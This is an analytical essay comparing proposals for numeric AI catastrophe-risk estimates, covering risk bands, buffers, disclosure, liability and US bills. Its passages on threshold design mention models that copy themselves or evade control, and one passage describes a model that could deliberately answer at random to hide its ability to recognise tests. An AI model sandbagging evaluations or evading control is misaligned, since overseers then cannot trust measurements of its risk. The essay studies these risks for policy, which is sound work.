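| Discrimination | Bias exceeds industry standards and leads to a substantial disparity | Ratios of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups' outcomes suggest little disparity |
| Cyber attacks | The model can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks | None |
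| Loss of human oversight | The model can copy itself, or substantially speeds up AI research | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | False information causes immediate, severe harm that its spread could worsen | None |
| Toxic content | The model produces illegal content on request | None |
| Economic disruption | Job losses leave large groups of people with no means to live | None |

None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe. The closest is the limit of 25 percentage points, which can refer to an attacker's chance of success, but it leaves out how many people would try. It is also an absolute increase at a single stage of an attack, so it can miss a large change in the whole attack. Suppose a weapon takes four stages, and a novice has a 5% chance of completing each one. If a model raises each chance to 25%, no stage gains 25 points. If experts complete each stage 80% of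 the time, the model hasn't closed half the gap between novice and expert either. But the novice's chance of completing all four stages has risen from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 256, a 625-fold increase.

The Berkeley researchers point out a different weakness in their deception figure. A model that guesses should be right half the time, so a score of 60% suggests that a model has some ability to recognise a test. But a model that is much better at recognising tests could deliberately answer at random and score 50%. The researchers have low confidence in this figure and more confidence in the verbal threshold.

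The Berkeley researchers set their weapons limit well below the point where a model gives a novice an expert's abilities, partly because a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, since users can often get around them. This is stricter than the Oxford approach, in which a good safeguard can move a model into a lower tier. But Caputo and his co-authors accept that if attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable model may be unacceptable whatever safeguards its developer adds.

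The Berkeley researchers also want likelihoods, and think frontier developers should be responsible for estimating the risk of catastrophes because the task is so hard. Where experts can't agree, they suggest subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes an event will happen rather than how often it has happened before. They argue briefly that such figures could capture uncertainty that a model of the risk would otherwise leave out.

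This is reasonable, since an assessor who refuses to estimate the chance of misuse still has to act as if it were high or low. But a subjective probability shows what an assessor believes, and several assessors may share a belief for the same bad reason. The report also warns against relying only on probabilistic risk assessment, which could lead people to concentrate on the dangers whose probabilities are easiest to estimate.

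The three groups are not entirely independent. Wisakanto co-wrote the Oxford memo, and members of all three groups helped write the review by Ziosi and colleagues.

### Is a band as wide as the uncertainty?

Wisakanto and her co-authors argue that bands suit new kinds of risk because they avoid "false precision" and spare assessors the laborious work of stating how uncertain they are about every figure. They are clearly right about false precision, since nobody could justify an estimate of 1 in 333 over one of 1 in 340.

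It is more doubtful that bands avoid false precision, because their width is fixed in advance while the uncertainty varies. In the grid example, the chance that the capability exists might be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the chance of misuse from 10% to 40%, and the chance of harm from 1% to 10%. Multiplying the lowest values gives about 1 in 3,300, and multiplying the highest gives about 1 in 28. All three estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even a much narrower range could cover more than one band. In that case, an assessor who picked only the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would still be too precise.

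A single risk estimate can span several bands. In a study that the Berkeley researchers cite, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidental releases from biological laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. If each band covers a factor of ten, that range touches three bands. Critics disputed even this estimate because it depended on so many assumptions.

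For other steps, a band is too wide. A developer that has run 10,000 tests of a filter may know that the filter misses between 2% and 3% of dangerous requests. If the developer reports only a band from 1% to 10%, it discards good evidence, and readers could not tell if the filter later became three times worse. SaferAI's method avoids both problems by asking each expert for a range, which can be narrow for one factor and wide for another. But it takes too much expert time to use on the hundreds of scenarios that a broad search might produce.

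Bands are probably most useful for a first sort of the scenarios. The likelihood scale covers twelve powers of ten, so even an estimate that is off by a factor of ten can distinguish a 1-in-50 risk from a 1-in-a-million risk. Assessors could then spend their time on the scenarios near a limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise companies' safety policies for putting complicated risks into "overly simplified buckets". Their own method also sorts risks into bands, but the bands have defined limits and assessors have to explain their choice. When a system card rates a risk "low", the developer has neither defined the range nor had to explain the rating.

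### At a band's edge

A boundary at 1 in 1,000 puts risks of 1 in 990 and 1 in 1,010 in different bands, even though they are practically the same. This matters little if the bands only describe the risk, but a great deal if the higher band requires an expensive safeguard.

To show how a tier might work, the Oxford memo suggests that an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm could be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable. The expected harm is only about 12% higher in the second case, a difference smaller than the error in most estimates of AI risk.

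Exact estimates have the same problem wherever a rule sets a limit. But a reader who sees "1 in 950" knows that the risk is close to the boundary, while a reader who sees only the band doesn't. A developer with an estimate of 1 in 950 can also exploit the boundary. Reducing each of the three factors in the formula by only 2% would bring the estimate below 1 in 1,000, and no reviewer could show that such small changes were wrong.

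Caputo and his co-authors propose safety buffers, which put borderline systems in the higher tier. If a tier starts at 1 in 1,000 and estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, the buffer would put every system with an estimate above 1 in 3,000 in that tier. Buffers would be larger where measurements are worse, and in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more damage. This gives a developer a reason to improve its measurements, since a more accurate estimate could move its model down a tier.

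Buffers shift the boundaries between tiers but do not remove them, and they can become very large. If estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten and each tier covers a factor of ten, the buffers would move every system up a whole tier. Regulators might accept this for biological weapons, but they would in effect be using stricter tiers than the ones they had published.

The Berkeley researchers suggest looking at the upper end of the uncertainty range instead of the average. Suppose an uplift study finds that a model adds 18 percentage points to novices' success, with a margin of error of 12 points. The average is below the limit of 25 points, but the upper end is 30, so the researchers would recommend a larger study. If more volunteers brought the margin down to 5 points and the average stayed the same, the upper end would be 23 and the model would pass. Nobody can narrow the range for a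 nuclear-scale catastrophe this way.

### Adding up banded risks

Assessors can combine banded risks by adding the lower edges of the bands together and the upper edges together. Suppose they find 20 independent scenarios, each with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of them happens is between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. The upper estimate is still about ten times the lower one, as it was for each scenario, but the whole range is now above the band that any single scenario belongs to.

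The report card gives only the highest risk level among the scenarios, so 20 scenarios at that level get the same result as one. If a new ability created ten more ways to cause a disaster, the card would not change unless one of them was rated above the current highest level. Readers can't get the total risk by adding the levels, either. Two scenarios at level 5 don't add up to level 10, which isn't on the scale, and doubling a probability often isn't enough to reach even the next level.

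Adding up the scenarios automatically could count the same event twice, because the list of characteristics allows overlaps. The same grid attack, for example, might appear under both hacking knowledge and internet access. If nobody knows how far the 20 scenarios overlap, the total could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000, if they are all the same event, to 1 in 50, if they are all separate. Assessors would first have to remove the duplicates, and the count of scenarios and the written record would help them do so. Totals across several developers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

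Bands for severity add more uncertainty. A scenario with an annual probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and damage between $1 billion and $10 billion has an expected loss between $1 million and $100 million a year. If a tier has an expected-harm limit of $20 million a year, that range is too wide to determine whether the scenario falls within the limit.

Bands can even rank two risks in the wrong order. An attack with a 1 in 90 chance of causing $1.1 billion in damage falls in a higher likelihood band than one with a 1 in 110 chance of causing $9.9 billion, but both fall in the same severity band. Any table that gives more weight to a higher band will rank the first attack as worse, even though its expected loss is about $12 million a year and the second's is $90 million.

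### Disagreement within a team

Two assessors who choose the same band may disagree by almost a factor of ten, for instance if one estimates the risk at 1 in 110 and the other at 1 in 990. The difference matters only if the limit lies between their estimates.

Larger disagreements produce different bands. In Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure, team members whose separate estimates are far apart compare their assumptions in a variation on the Delphi technique, but they don't have to agree. The team then uses the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk.

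Suppose three assessors still disagree after this discussion and put the risk at 1 in 200, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 40,000. The report card will reflect only the 1 in 200 estimate. A reader would have to check the written record to learn that the other two assessors thought the risk was at least 15 times lower. This caution is understandable when the harm would be catastrophic, but the card presents the most worried assessor's opinion as the team's.

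Under this rule, the result also depends on the size of the team. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of ending up one band higher than most colleagues would, and can give a reasonable argument for it. A team of two will report the higher band 36% of the time, and a team of ten 89% of the time. A developer that consulted more people would tend to report a higher risk band for the same model. This gives developers a reason to consult fewer people, which is a particular problem because the method allows a single assessor, although its designers strongly recommend a team.

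The card would be more useful if it showed how many assessors chose each band, as well as the highest band chosen. A regulator could then distinguish a model that nine out of ten assessors consider dangerous from one that worries a single assessor, and ask that assessor what the others have missed.

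## Who would produce, check and receive the numbers?

A risk estimate changes what a developer does only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Under most of the proposals, the developer would produce the first estimate, because it knows its model best, and outsiders would check it. The proposals differ on who should receive the estimate and how much of the underlying analysis should come with it. Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in outside checks than in numeric estimates. The EU's Code of Practice accepts estimates in words, and two US texts from 2026 set numeric thresholds for how severe a harm must be but apparently not for how likely it must be.

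### Five possible recipients

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 250 chance that its new model will help cause a grid blackout within a year. Each possible recipient could use the figure differently.

| Recipient | What it could do with the figure | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Delay the release or pay for more safeguards | It answers to investors who profit from the release |
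| Regulator | Compare the figure with a legal limit, or add up the figures from several companies | It may have no experts who can dispute the developer's assumptions |
| Independent auditor | Redo the calculation with other evidence | It can report a problem but usually can't stop a release |
| Insurer | Set a premium, refuse cover or insist on a safeguard | It loses no more than the policy pays out |
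| Public | Put pressure on companies and politicians, and compare predictions with events | It sees the least evidence |

Boards matter most in the proposals that rely on a company to restrain itself. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company notify its board when an estimate exceeds the limit, and Campos and colleagues would have a board committee oversee senior managers. Kierans and colleagues want developers to create independent safety boards that can halt development when risks exceed an acceptable level. Wasil and colleagues want the developer's evidence to go to a regulator, and Touzet and colleagues would have independent experts audit it first. Tegmark wants companies to publish comparable figures so that the public can pressure them.

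Insurers appear less often. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) gives a central role to underwriters, who estimate an insurer's possible losses. An insurer has a good reason to be accurate, because it loses money if its estimate is too low and loses customers if it is too high. But this incentive covers only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a disaster that costs $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The insurer's expected payout is $10 million a year, while the expected damage is $500 million. A premium based on the insurer's own losses would therefore reflect only 2% of the expected damage.

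### Building the estimate and challenging it

At the workshop on AI risk models that Jackson and colleagues described in September 2026, some of the 22 experts argued that developers should build at least the baseline risk models. They said outside evaluators should then check, challenge or extend those models with independent information. In the grid example, the developer knows how often its safeguards fail, but a government agency may know more about the attackers. If the agency expected 40 groups to try instead of 20, the estimate would rise from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 125.

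Outside evaluators need expertise in both AI and the system that might be attacked. A power grid specialist may not know how an AI model would change an attack, and an AI researcher may not know which parts of a grid are vulnerable. Participants thought that these skills aren't always found in the same place, so the choice of team could affect the result.

They also wanted a rule, familiar from financial auditing, that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. Otherwise, an evaluator that had helped write a risk model would be checking its own assumptions. SaferAI, for example, helped the company G42 write a safety policy and later graded it. The grading was research, but an official audit would have broken the rule.

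Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning evaluators at random. Suppose five of ten qualified evaluators would approve a borderline model. A developer that could choose its evaluator might well find one of the five, whereas random assignment would give it only a 50% chance of approval. Random assignment removes evaluators' incentive to attract customers by being lenient, though it doesn't make them more accurate.

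### How much should each recipient see?

If a scenario is detailed enough for experts to estimate its risk, an attacker may be able to follow it. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which a recipient's security clearance or legal role determines how much they see. The public might learn that the added risk of a blackout is 1 in 250 and comes mostly from skilled criminal groups. A regulator might receive the probability of each stage of the attack, and only a cleared technical body would learn which weaknesses the attackers would exploit.

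Participants thought that a risk model's structure (which factors it includes and how they affect each other) may often be more useful to share than its exact values, which are more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. But a reader who sees only the structure can't tell whether the developer assumed 20 attackers or 200, and that difference alone could change the result tenfold. A developer could probably publish some values safely, such as a rough number of attackers, while withholding the details of an attack.

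The purpose of the estimate also affects how much detail it needs. A regulator comparing results with a preset limit needs a fairly simple risk model that others can rerun. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar danger can use a more complicated one.

### Does writing down a risk create liability?

If a developer reports a dangerous scenario before finding a way to prevent it and the harm then occurs, victims could use the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Workshop participants warned that developers, evaluators and even governments may have strong reasons to suppress such information. Jackson and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, which would protect people who report in good faith.

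Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about the existing law. They argue that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability, because US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could treat a voluntary standard, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

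They ask developers to document much more than final test results:

- before training, the abilities they intend the model to have and the risks they foresee;
- during development, every dangerous ability they discover, their safety measures, and the reasons for any decision to accept a risk;
- a procedure to pause and assess the model if an unexpected ability emerges, and a plan to halt development if the risk is unacceptable;
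- for each major release, a safety case that covers unexpected abilities found during training.

They would also give outside auditors access to the model's internal workings during development, and have companies share reports of new behaviour after release. They want developers to disclose enough for outsiders to check safety claims, while protecting sensitive information. None of these recommendations specifically requires a probability.

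A probability would make the tugboat reasoning much easier to apply. Suppose a developer has recorded a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion accident, and its records show that it rejected a $2 million safeguard that would have halved the risk. The safeguard would have prevented $5 million of expected damage in its first year. A victim's lawyer could present that calculation to a court, but could do much less if the risk were recorded only as "low".

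Records therefore help a company that acted on its estimate and hurt one that ignored it. This assigns blame sensibly, but it gives a company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards a reason never to make an estimate. A safe harbour would help if it protected the report but left the company liable for how it dealt with the danger. If it also protected the company's response, the company could disclose a risk, do nothing about it and escape liability.

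Kierans and colleagues propose another incentive, a cap on liability for developers that a federal body certifies as safe. They base it on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident to the amount of insurance available to it. They acknowledge that this doesn't limit the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap, so certification would have to reduce the risk substantially to justify it.

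### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues are less worried about who holds the figure than about what it leaves out. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events will miss the other two groups. Their remedy is a repeated process with three steps:

1. Scenario writers describe catastrophes in detail, including the causes and what might have prevented them.
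2. Insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each one.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures.

They begin with a standard insurance formula for the total loss over a period *t*, X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of events in the period and each Z is the loss from one event. In the simplest version, events happen independently at a steady average rate, so the expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event.

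Suppose past AI accidents happened twice a year and cost $100 million each. An analyst who used only this record would expect losses of $200 million a year. Scenario writers then describe three events that have never happened, and underwriters estimate them as follows:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 500 | $50 billion | $100 million |
| B | 1 in 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
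| C | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The expected total rises to $500 million, 60% of which was missing from the historical record. The new total still leaves out anything the writers didn't imagine. The process can also calm exaggerated fears, because an underwriter can examine each step of a written scenario and may find that one is very unlikely.

Insurers already do part of this work for terrorism. In 2024, a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The questionnaire specified 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but not that they can estimate its probability, because the programme told them to assume that the bomb exploded.

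Carpenter and colleagues recommend, based on their mathematical model, that scenario writers and underwriters work independently. This seems wise, since somebody who has spent weeks on a story may come to think it more likely than it is. They also recommend detailed scenarios, but these are hard for underwriters to assign probabilities to. A radioactive bomb going off at one corner of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is almost impossible, so an underwriter has to decide which similar attacks to count. One underwriter might count any radioactive bomb in Atlanta and another any in the country, so their probabilities could differ enormously even if they agreed about the threat of terrorism.

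Underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes either, so their figures would depend on judgement as much as the SaferAI experts' figures do. The scenario writing may be the more useful half of the proposal, because SaferAI's researchers mostly chose attacks that were already common, and a separate team could look for the ones they left out.

### Lessons from climate science and aviation

If several groups estimated the same risk, someone would have to compare their results. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that draws on many independent climate models and publishes a joint assessment. An AI panel could do the same for risk models without choosing a single one.

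Jackson and colleagues also noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. They said its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low figures. Suppose nine groups put a yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 920, but a panel that left out the tenth group to reach agreement would report 1 in 10,000, about 11 times lower. A smaller expert body might resist this pressure better, but it could struggle to win trust or get information from companies.

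Participants drew another lesson from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety problems. They said it was a response to companies' hesitation to share data directly with regulators. NASA is a government agency, but it doesn't regulate airlines. For AI, the participants wanted a trusted third party outside both government and industry. This body could supply the counts of incidents and near misses that risk modellers lack.

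Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of the model or the incident could easily identify the developer.

### The EU accepts estimates in words

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to model and estimate systemic risks, including large-scale misuse and loss of control. They may express the estimates in numbers, ranges or words, so a developer can report that a harm is "unlikely" and "severe" without giving a probability.

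The Code is more demanding about methods, but vague. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts disagree about its meaning. If quantitative risk models became the accepted standard, a developer might have to use one even if it reported the result in words.

The recipient could then ask for the calculation behind the estimate. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Office can request a developer's internal documentation. People who sue a developer may not get the same access, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped plaintiffs obtain records about high-risk AI systems. The AI Office might therefore see figures that courts and the public never see.

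### The FRONTIER Act requires a comparison but not a figure

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to requiring a calculation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on July 23 with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its heaviest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

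Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain weapons, a serious act without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

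Nobody can apply this test properly without some idea of the probability. Yet the bill's reporting and verification sections don't require the developer or the verifier to file one as a number. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, describes no such duty in the remaining sections either. The recipients would get other information:

| Recipient | What it would receive |
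|---|---|
| Public | The developer's safety framework, the results of its risk assessments for new models, and a redacted copy of the verifier's report |
| Commerce Department | The verifier's report at least every six months, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use |
| Verifier | Unredacted records, and access to staff and systems |
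| State attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports and the verifier's reports |

The bill would allow all of the risk assessments to be expressed in words alone. The safety framework must identify "risk thresholds", but these are for deciding whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, so they are what researchers normally call capability thresholds. The Commerce Department might be able to ask for numbers later, because the bill lets it set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments.

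The comparison with benefits could also permit very large risks. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and creates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, even though its risk is 100 times a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000. Once the benefits exceed the expected loss, the definition doesn't seem to require further safeguards, even one that costs $1 million and halves the risk. The British nuclear rule would require that safeguard, because it makes operators keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate. A developer could also pass by exaggerating the benefits, which may be as hard to check as the risk.

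The bill follows some of the workshop's advice. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licences if the models they verify fall short, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be cautious. However, a verifier would recommend improvements and later judge whether the developer's response was adequate, which comes close to auditing its own advice.

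Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, while developers would get much narrower protection. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly misleading the public in their reports on new models, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An estimate that met this standard would not break the rule if it later proved wrong, though victims might still sue.

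The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent" (present or impending) catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Under approval regulation, the developer would instead have to prove the model was safe before releasing it.

### Anthropic's draft sets a limit on severity

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were a "foreseeable, imminent" risk that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report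 such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

The draft is private, and published accounts of it mention no minimum probability. A judge would apparently have to infer how likely a disaster must be from the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model kills 10 million people within a year means 10,000 expected deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that the danger isn't imminent. An attack almost certain to kill 51 people the next day would clearly qualify.

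The draft grew out of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026. The framework also uses a verbal test, under which governments could block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Unlike the draft bill, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without first asking a judge.

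An earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the government more of the work. The Energy Department would test advanced models to probe the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The regulator would then produce risk evidence as well as receive it, though its tests would not necessarily lead to a published probability.

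### Where the US texts stood in December 2026

Neither text appeared close to becoming law at the start of December. The FRONTIER Act, now numbered H.R. 9925, seems to have made no progress in committee since July. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

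Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, as HPPR reported in *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Democrats have resisted overriding state AI laws, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some of them, so supporters of the two proposals may have to give up some of those provisions. A new version could require a numeric estimate, but none of these sponsors has publicly made that a priority.

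## How would the proposals judge the same model?

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model that could help somebody carry out an attack causing over $1 billion in damage. Its assessors' best guess is that the model will lead to such an attack at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, but they are very unsure and see a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 100. The limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. The model passes if the developer compares the best guess with the limit, but fails if it uses the 1 in 100 figure. None of the five main proposals specifies which point in the assessors' range to use. The result can also depend on whether the limit covers total or added risk, whether it covers one developer or all of them, and whether benefits count.

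### Median, mean or upper bound

The best guess is a median, which means the assessors think the true rate is as likely to be higher as lower. To calculate a mean, they need a curve for the whole range. Suppose they use a lognormal curve, in which an error by any given factor is as likely upwards as downwards. Its mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the spread of the natural logarithm of the rate. The 95th percentile here is 100 times the median, so σ is ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.8. The mean is then about 50 times the median, or 1 in 200 a year.

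The model therefore passes on the median, which is one tenth of the limit. It fails on the mean, which is five times the limit, and on the 95th percentile, which is ten times the limit.

The mean is much higher than the median because errors in the two directions don't cancel out. A true rate 100 times the best guess would be higher by 99 in 10,000, while one 100 times smaller would be lower by less than 1 in 10,000. About 88% of the mean comes from the highest-risk 5% of the curve.

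The median shows whether the model probably meets the limit. This model probably does, since the curve gives a 79% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The mean shows how many attacks to expect. A regulator that approved 200 models like this one should expect about one attack a year, whereas the median would imply one every 50 years. The 95th percentile shows how high the risk could plausibly be.

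The mean seems the best of the three for a limit meant to protect the public, because the expected damage depends on it. The median doesn't change if the assessors decide that the worst cases are ten times worse than they had thought.

The mean depends on the part of the curve that assessors know least about. Almost a third of this mean comes from rates above one attack a year, which the assessors probably don't believe. But even if they treated every rate above 1 in 100 as exactly 1 in 100, the mean would be about 1 in 890, still slightly over the limit.

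A developer could also pass a test based on the mean by claiming to be more certain. If its assessors kept the same best guess but put the 95th percentile at 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 100, the mean would fall to about 1 in 1,030. An outsider would find it hard to show that 1 in 300 was wrong. The 95th percentile would still be over the limit, but the choice of the 95th is somewhat arbitrary. Under the original estimates, the model would pass at the 75th percentile and fail at the 80th.

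### How the proposals handle uncertainty

Koessler and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for a stricter limit. They want a "margin of safety" that grows with the severity and permanence of the harm, but they don't specify its size or which statistic, such as the mean or median, to compare with the limit. For this model, comparing the median with a limit of 1 in 50,000 would be about as strict as comparing the mean with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

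They also describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. If the same rule applied to financial damage and the limit for a $1 billion attack were 1 in 1,000, the limit for a $10 billion attack would be 1 in 100,000. A rule that capped probability times damage would allow 1 in 10,000.

SaferAI's preferred limit is a product of that kind, which suggests that developers should report the mean, because expected loss is an average. But Campos and colleagues don't say so. They ask for upper-bound estimates of what a model can do, not of the risk it creates. A developer could follow that advice by entering a cautious test score into its risk model and still report the median risk.

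The Oxford memo's safety buffers could work as an upper bound. Caputo and colleagues want the buffer to reflect the possible measurement error. If it covered the full factor of 100 between this model's median and its 95th percentile, any estimate above 1 in 100,000 would count as over the limit, and the model would fail even on its median. If the buffer covered only a factor of five, the model would pass. The memo doesn't specify how much of the error a buffer has to cover.

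Wisakanto and colleagues come closest to a rule by taking the team's highest reasonable estimate. If everyone agrees on the same curve, though, the team still has to decide which point on it to report. Wisakanto and colleagues list error bars as a subject for future research.

The choice between the mean and the median changes which of their likelihood bands the estimate falls in. The mean of 1 in 200 falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, while the median lies at the bottom edge of the band below. A loss of $1 billion is in the second of their six severity levels, "tragic", which starts at $200 million and includes a plane crash among its examples. The next level starts at $7 billion. An attack causing "over $1 billion" could belong to the second level or any higher one, so assessors would have to divide the harm by size and estimate a likelihood for each part.

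Wasil and colleagues want the developer to show that the risk is below the limit. This suggests comparing the limit with the upper bound of the risk estimate, since a 79% chance of meeting the limit doesn't show that the model is safe. However, they don't set a confidence level. The Berkeley researchers recommend using the upper end of the range for the results of uplift studies, but not for the yearly risk of a catastrophe.

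A regulator could settle this by setting a limit on "the mean yearly rate" instead of "the risk". It would still have to check that the developer had reported its range honestly.

### Total risk or added risk

Suppose that the mean of 1 in 200 covers every such attack by the groups that would use the model, including attacks they would have carried out without it. The added risk then depends on what those groups would otherwise do.

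If their rate without AI would be 1 in 1,000, the model adds 1 in 250, which is over the limit. If they would otherwise use a competitor's model, and their rate with it would be 1 in 220, the model adds only 1 in 2,200 and passes, even when the mean is used.

For harms that already exist, such as cyber attacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to estimate how much risk a model adds. For a harm that only AI can cause, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, there is no baseline risk to subtract. They don't choose a baseline, and they leave open whether it may include a company's own earlier models.

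Koessler and colleagues use "absolute" risk to mean added risk in percentage points, while Wisakanto and colleagues use it to mean the whole level of risk. Two assessors who agree about a model's risks could therefore report its absolute risk as 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 200.

The other proposals are less explicit about the baseline. SaferAI's limit covers the risk from AI systems, which is consistent with comparing against a world without AI, but Campos and colleagues don't define a baseline. Caputo and colleagues suggest that existing records of cyber attacks could provide one for that field.

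### One developer or all of them

Suppose five developers each release a model with a mean risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the attacks are separate events, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1 in 200, five times the limit. To keep the whole industry within 1 in 1,000, each developer would have to stay below about 1 in 5,000.

All five models would count towards SaferAI's limit, but neither SaferAI nor Caputo and colleagues explain how to divide a total among developers. Equal shares would be simple, but each new developer would reduce everyone else's share, and a small developer would get as much as a large one.

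Regulators have added up risks before, though not across companies. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US space industry had separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. It then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. The change made licensing simpler and let a launch company accept more risk from one danger if it reduced another. An industry-wide AI limit would need similar trades between competitors.

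Adding the estimates can also overstate the risk. If one criminal group would use whichever of the five models was available, the five estimates are for the same attack, and the total risk is close to 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the analysis of failures shared by several AI systems to later work.

Interchangeable models create a further problem for limits on added risk. If any one of the five disappeared, the group would use another, so each developer could truthfully report that its model added almost nothing. Yet the group might be unable to attack if none of the five existed. To measure how much risk the industry adds, a regulator has to compare the present with a world without any of these models.

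Medians make the total risk across developers harder to see. Suppose five developers each have a model like the first one, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 100. All five pass on the median. If the errors in their estimates are unrelated, there is about a 68% chance that at least one model's true risk is over the limit. If all five used the same experts and made the same error, the chance is 21%, but if one is over the limit, all five are. Means can be added, and these five total about one attack every 40 years, provided the attacks are separate.

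### Whether benefits count

Suppose, for illustration, that the average attack would cost $3 billion and the model brings benefits of $1 billion a year. At the mean rate of 1 in 200, the expected damage is $15 million a year, so the model easily passes if a developer only has to show that the benefits are greater. The benefits would still equal the damage if the model caused such an attack every three years.

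A proposal that weighs benefits against expected harm requires the mean rate, even if it doesn't specify a statistic. Using the median rate would put the expected damage at $300,000 a year, which is 50 times too low.

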